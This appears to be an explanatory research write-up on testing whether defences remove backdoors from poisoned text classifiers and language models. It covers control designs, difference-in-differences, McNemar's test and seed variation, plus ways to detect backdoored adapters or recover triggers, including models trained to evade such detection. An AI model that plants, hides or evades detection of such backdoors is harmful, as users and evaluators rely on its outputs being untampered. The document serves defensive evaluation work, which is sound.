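BEEAR and CROW work well against dirty-label backdoors but hardly at all against clean-label ones. RepGuard does the reverse, and DeCE is mediocre against both. Averaging over all the attacks, including a third trigger that is a short phrase, hides these differences: on SST-2, BEEAR averages 54%, RepGuard 63% and DeCE 65%.

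To explain the pattern, Zeng and colleagues start from the margin, the model's raw score for the target label minus its score for the original label. They measure it for a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger, and calculate

> interaction = (poisoned, with trigger − poisoned, without) − (clean, with trigger − clean, without)

This follows the same logic as the excess ASR, but it can detect a shift too small to change the label. For dirty-label attacks on Gemma-2-9B with AG's News, the interaction makes up at least 86.6% of the total shift. The trigger alone moves the clean model's margin by no more than 0.7, out of a total of 15 or more, which fits the low baselines others have found for news stories. If a tester replaced the poisoned model with a repaired one, an interaction well above zero would suggest that part of the backdoor remains, even if the ASR is low.

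They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They take the 60 features that contribute most to the shift and sort them by when each is active. In the dirty-label models, 27 to 35 of the 60 respond strongly only when the poisoned model sees the trigger. In the clean-label models, only 10 to 16 do, and 23 to 26 are mixed features that also help process ordinary text.

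Zeng and colleagues conclude that a dirty-label backdoor is a fairly separate component of the model, which suits defences designed to find one, while a clean-label backdoor is entangled with the model's normal processing. This makes sense because a clean-label attack always pairs the trigger with real evidence for the target label.

An experiment supports this explanation by resetting suspicious features to reference values while the model runs. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the ASR fell to 15.4% or less in every setting, for both kinds of backdoor. This is good evidence that the features matter, although the reported ASR is the lowest achievable with little loss of accuracy, which favours the method. A matching control would reset an equal number of random features. The experiment doesn't directly show why BEEAR fails on clean-label backdoors, which would require checking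 which features are still active after BEEAR is applied.

The table of defences also either has the wrong label or mixes results from two models. On SST-2 and AG's News, all twelve undefended ASRs listed for Llama match the figures that the paper gives elsewhere for Gemma, and several differ from those it gives for Llama. The undefended ASRs of the two models differ by only a few points in most of these settings, so a mix-up in that row would not explain a gap between 10% and 94%. But the feature counts come from Gemma, so if the defence results are from Llama, linking the two assumes that both models store their backdoors in the same way.

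## A test design that combines the controls, with a worked example

Each control rules out one explanation for a high or low attack success rate (ASR) and leaves others open:

| Control | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained model (used for ASRD) | Flips that the trigger causes without a backdoor | Harm done by the defence |
| Retraining without the poisoned examples | The same flips, with the data a perfect filter would leave | Harm from a defence that edits inputs or weights |
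| Label-verified set | Texts whose correct label changed | Distribution shift and ordinary error |
| Control trigger | A reaction to odd text in general | A backdoor that also responds to the control |
| Clean-trained model with the same defence | Harm that the defence does to any model | Harm that it does only to poisoned models |
| Sham edit | A fall in ASR from general damage | A suppressed backdoor |
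| Retuning test | A suppressed backdoor | The cause of a high ASR before retuning |

Most of these controls fit into one grid. Its rows are four models: clean-trained, poisoned, clean-trained and defended, and poisoned and defended. Its columns are four versions of the same non-target texts: original, control-triggered, triggered, and the triggered texts that remain after label verification. Every model classifies every version, which gives 16 target-label rates. Sham edits and retuning tests need extra models, so testers can leave them until the grid suggests that the defence worked. The grid combines published experiments and is not an established standard.

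A defence that filters training data has to run on the clean dataset too, even though that dataset contains no poison. A defence that rewrites inputs should rewrite them once, and both defended models should use the same saved texts.

### A precedent from image classifiers

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) has the closest published design, although it measures clean accuracy instead of ASR. It runs the same defence on a poisoned image classifier and on a "never-poisoned twin", a model with the same training recipe and random seed but practically no poison. On the BadNets attack, seven of eight defences reduced the twin's accuracy, by amounts ranging from 0.13 points for ordinary fine-tuning to 5.70 for I-BAU, and the eighth, ABL, destroyed it. I-BAU reduced the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned model's, so the published loss can't be due only to removing a backdoor.

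Testing the twin also revealed a flaw in BackdoorBench, a widely used image benchmark. For three attacks, the first scheduled drop in the learning rate comes at the epoch when training stops, so it never takes effect and the poisoned models end up less accurate than they should be. Fine-tuning then improves them, so the defence appears to raise accuracy. For one of these attacks, WaNet, three fine-tuning defences also improved the never-poisoned twin, by 1.84 points on average. When Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule, the twin lost 0.78 points instead.

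A similar accident could distort a text classifier's ASR. If further training helps an undertrained model classify strangely phrased text correctly, its ASR will fall for a reason unrelated to the backdoor. A clean-trained model with the same training schedule and defence would show the same improvement.

### The difference in differences

Write r(model, texts) for the share of texts to which a model gives the target label. Let P be the poisoned and defended model and C the clean-trained and defended one. The trigger raises each model's rate by some amount:

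> rise in P = r(P, triggered) − r(P, original)
>
> rise in C = r(C, triggered) − r(C, original)

The difference in differences is the rise in P minus the rise in C. Rearranging the four terms gives

> [r(P, triggered) − r(C, triggered)] − [r(P, original) − r(C, original)]

which is the excess ASR minus the same gap on original texts. If the defence left P three points more inclined to answer "positive" on every kind of text, the excess ASR would be 3 points and the difference in differences would be 0. Both rates have to come from the same texts, so after label verification the original column should include only the originals of the triggered texts that remain.

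The calculation measures a surviving backdoor only if P and C would react equally to the trigger if neither had a backdoor. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) relies on a similar assumption to measure how much a language model's forecasting scores gain from already knowing the outcomes. It notes that the control model doesn't need the same general ability as the target, because constant differences cancel, but it must respond in the same way to the change under study. A control that responds too weakly makes the effect look larger than it is. For a classifier, a reference model that handles biblical English unusually well would make a repaired model look backdoored.

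As a partial check, an evaluator can repeat the calculation with control-triggered texts in place of triggered ones. The result should be close to zero. If it isn't, either the two models react differently to odd text in general, or the backdoor responds to the control trigger.

The assumption can also fail because the defence treats the two models differently. Some defences repair a model only when a detector finds a trigger, so they may leave the clean-trained model untouched. Xu and colleagues treat "detect, then repair if necessary" as a single policy. Under that policy an untouched twin loses nothing, but forcing the repair on a never-poisoned twin lowered its score by 3.40 points. It would make sense to report both versions for text classifiers, because the policy result shows what a user would experience, while the forced repair is the better control for damage from the repair itself.

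Rates near 0 or 100% also limit what the test can detect. If C has a high rate, a surviving backdoor can raise it only slightly, as with ASRD. If C gives the target label to only 1% of triggered texts, the ASR can barely fall even if P has begun to avoid that label.

Even away from these limits, the difference in differences depends on the scale. Suppose a trigger doubles the odds of the target label in two models that have no backdoor. The target-label rate rises from 10% to 18.2% in one model and from 30% to 46.2% in the other. The difference in differences is 8 percentage points, even though the trigger doubled the odds in both. When the rates on original texts differ much, the evaluator should repeat the calculation with log odds, or with the models' raw scores, as Zeng and colleagues did for their interaction measure.

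### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator tests a defence on 900 negative film reviews, with "positive" as the target label, and adds a style trigger to each. Annotators find that 90 of the rewritten reviews are no longer clearly negative, which leaves 810. To keep the example simple, suppose that all 810 control rewrites kept their label. These are the target-label rates in per cent:

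| Model | Original (810) | Control (810) | All triggered (900) | Verified triggered (810) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 8.0 | 12.0 | 22.3 | 17.0 |
| Poisoned | 8.5 | 14.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Clean-trained and defended | 9.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Poisoned and defended | 10.0 | 15.1 | 30.0 | 25.1 |

Under this design, the defence removed about 93% of the removable ASR. A conventional evaluation would report only that the ASR fell from 96% to 30%, which suggests that a good part of the backdoor is still there. Of the 270 reviews behind that 30%, 67 are among the 90 that lost their label. The other 203 are among the 810 that kept it, and the defended clean-trained model also gives the target label to 162 of those 810. The two controls therefore leave 41 reviews unexplained.

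The defence also did some harm, raising the clean-trained model's rate from 17% to 20% on the verified reviews and from 8% to 9% on the originals. Using the undefended clean-trained model as the reference would have made the three-point rise on the verified reviews look like an effect of the backdoor.

On the original reviews, the defended poisoned model gives the target label to 81 and the defended clean-trained model to 73. The trigger therefore adds 122 reviews to the count for the poisoned model and 89 for the clean-trained one, a difference in differences of 33 reviews, or 4.1 points. The same calculation with the control trigger gives one review, or 0.1 points, so the two models seem to react similarly to unusual style.

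### The paired interval and McNemar's test

Since both models classified the same 810 reviews, the evaluator can compare their answers one by one:

| | Poisoned and defended: positive | Poisoned and defended: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained and defended: positive | 140 | 22 |
| Clean-trained and defended: negative | 63 | 585 |

The excess ASR depends only on the reviews where the models disagree. With b = 63, c = 22 and n = 810, it is

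> excess = (b − c)/n = 41/810 = 5.1 points

Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the standard 95% interval for a difference between paired proportions:

> (b − c)/n ± 1.96 × (1/n) × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n )

The margin of error here is 2.2 points, so the interval runs from 2.9 to 7.3. If the evaluator treated the two rates as coming from separate sets of reviews, the interval would run from 1.0 to 9.1. Pairing narrows the interval because the models agree on most reviews, including 140 that both get wrong.

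Other formulas hardly change the result at this sample size. The Bonett–Price method, which adds one to each count of disagreements, gives 2.8 to 7.3. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) cites simulations in which the common methods give fairly similar results above 50 pairs, if the data are not too sparse.

McNemar's test asks whether the disagreements lean too far in one direction to be chance. If the two models had the same true rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

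> χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 41²/85 = 19.8

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 19.8 about once in 100,000 tests. Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 18.8 here. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against this correction because it makes the test too conservative. It recommends either the plain version or a "mid-p" version, whose error rate never exceeded the nominal 5% in any of the 9,595 scenarios tested.

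The difference in differences needs a different interval because it uses four answers for each review. Each answer counts as 1 if it is the target label and 0 otherwise. These scores give one difference in differences per review, and the estimate is the average of the 810 values. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √810.

### Why one run per model is not enough

The interval and the test both describe two particular trained models. If the evaluator trained both models again, the excess might be 1 point or 9. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes comparing two finished classifiers from comparing two ways of producing them. A claim that a defence works is about a way of producing models. McNemar's test suits finished classifiers, but it doesn't measure variation from the choice of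 training data or randomness in training.

The 85 disagreements make up 10.5% of the 810 reviews, which is unremarkable in itself. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning the same architecture with a different random seed changed about 8% of predictions on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The split of 63 to 22 is suspicious, but training can also produce a lopsided split if one run happens to predict "positive" more often on odd text.

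The variation between runs depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of about 4.3 points of accuracy on one language task and 0.3 on another. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), the variation was greatest on small datasets, and the best of many runs was substantially better than a typical one. An evaluator who repaired a model several times and reported only the best result would overstate the defence's usual performance.

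ASR can vary widely between runs even when clean accuracy is stable. Lelle poisoned a small classifier with 22 examples in three runs with different random seeds. The ASR averaged 68.9% with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, while clean accuracy averaged 96.8%. With 24 examples, the ASR averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A filter that removes most but not all poisoned examples could easily leave a number in this unstable range, so a single run with a low ASR might make it look like a complete defence.

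Cui and colleagues averaged five runs when they tested backdoors in pre-trained models because the results fluctuated so much, but they state in their checklist that they did not report error bars.

Each replicate should repeat the whole procedure, from choosing the poisoned examples to applying the defence. Xu and colleagues do this and calculate their intervals across complete runs. They also compare never-poisoned models that differ only in seed, to see how large a difference can arise without a backdoor.

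Suppose the evaluator in the example repeats everything four more times and the excess ASRs are 5.1, 0.4, 6.2, −1.3 and 3.1 points. The mean is 2.7 and the standard deviation 3.1. With five runs, the 95% interval is

> 2.7 ± 2.78 × 3.1/√5

or about −1.2 to 6.6. One pair of models made a surviving backdoor look almost certain, but five pairs leave it open. If the spread stayed the same, it would take about twelve runs to narrow the interval to two points on either side.

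With only a few runs, the evaluator also cannot rule out a high rate of complete failure. If none of five repaired models has a detectable backdoor, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 45%. With no failures in 30 models, it is just under 10%.

Repeated fine-tuning from one pre-trained model may still understate the variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared BERT models from different pre-training runs. On ordinary test data, these agreed only 1 to 2% less often than models from a single pre-training run, but the gap was much larger on test sets unlike the training data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pre-training seed accounted for 89.9% of the variation in how well fine-tuned models generalised. That figure comes from seven seeds chosen to cover the full range of outcomes, but pre-training also mattered more than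 fine-tuning among 43 randomly chosen seeds. Repeated fine-tuning is enough to support a claim about one public version of BERT, but a broader claim needs several pre-trained models.

### Reading the pattern of results

A small experiment can miss a large effect, so a non-significant test doesn't prove removal. Before testing, the evaluator should set a margin, the largest excess ASR that would still count as removal. A margin of 3 points would be reasonable in the example, though it depends on how much harm each misclassified text could do.

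| Pattern | Reading |
|---|---|
| The poisoned model starts far above the clean-trained one. After the defence, the whole interval for the excess on verified texts lies within the margin across runs. | Backdoor removed, if the retuning test agrees |
| The defended poisoned model stays above the defended clean-trained one by more than the margin on verified triggered texts, but not on original or control texts. | Backdoor remaining |
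| Annotators reject many triggered texts, and the clean-trained model's rate falls sharply on the verified set. | Trigger damages meaning |
| The defence raises the clean-trained model's rate, and annotators find that its edits changed or obscured labels. | Defence damages text |
| The defended poisoned model scores below the defended clean-trained one on both original and triggered texts, and misses more texts that deserve the target label. | Model avoids the target label |
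| The interval extends from inside the margin to outside it, or the clean-trained rate is close to 100%. | Undecided |

More than one of these readings can apply at once. In the example, the trigger damaged some reviews, and the five runs are inconclusive about the backdoor. The defence also raised the clean-trained model's rate, but only annotators could establish whether it damaged the text or the model. If a defence edits only the weights, the same rise suggests a weaker model. In tasks with more than two labels, triggered accuracy would help detect garbled text.

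The grid contains only non-target texts, so another column is needed to detect whether a model avoids the target label. The evaluator should add ordinary positive reviews and check how many each model classifies as positive.

Avoidance can also cancel out the effect of a surviving backdoor and leave the excess ASR near zero. An unusually large number of disagreements in the paired table would be a warning of this. The evaluator could then check whether the flips towards the target label recur in other runs and whether they disappear with the control trigger.

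If the defended poisoned model scores high on both triggered and control texts, the grid can't show whether the backdoor is broad or the defence makes the model fragile only when it has been poisoned. More controls and a sham edit would help.

### What a user without the trigger can do

A laboratory evaluator can fill in the whole grid because they planted the backdoor. Someone who downloads a finished classifier usually has neither the trigger nor the training data. Without triggered texts, this user can't calculate the ASR or run a retuning test.

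The user can still look for signs of a backdoor. Lelle tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users download and add to a language model, by trying random prefixes on each. The method separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when some prefixes resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters without false alarms. But it relied on thresholds from adapters already known to be clean or poisoned, and one of its two statistics failed entirely on a trigger made of common English words. A check of the weights alone also worked perfectly on the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it scored 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

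*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to find a candidate trigger without running the suspect model. The method recovered an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. In eight models trained with a penalty to evade the method, the true token no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in some individual parts of the weights.

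A user who has a candidate token can insert it into some texts and compare the model's answers with those for several control tokens. If only the candidate pushes most texts towards one label, the user has good reason to reject the model. If the answers don't change, the backdoor may need the rest of the trigger phrase, or the candidate may be wrong.

With clean labelled data, the user could fine-tune the same public base model as a rough reference. Xu and colleagues use a separately trained clean model this way and find that its error averages out if it was trained with the same recipe as the suspect model. A different recipe may bias the comparison, and someone who has only the downloaded file often can't find out which recipe was used.
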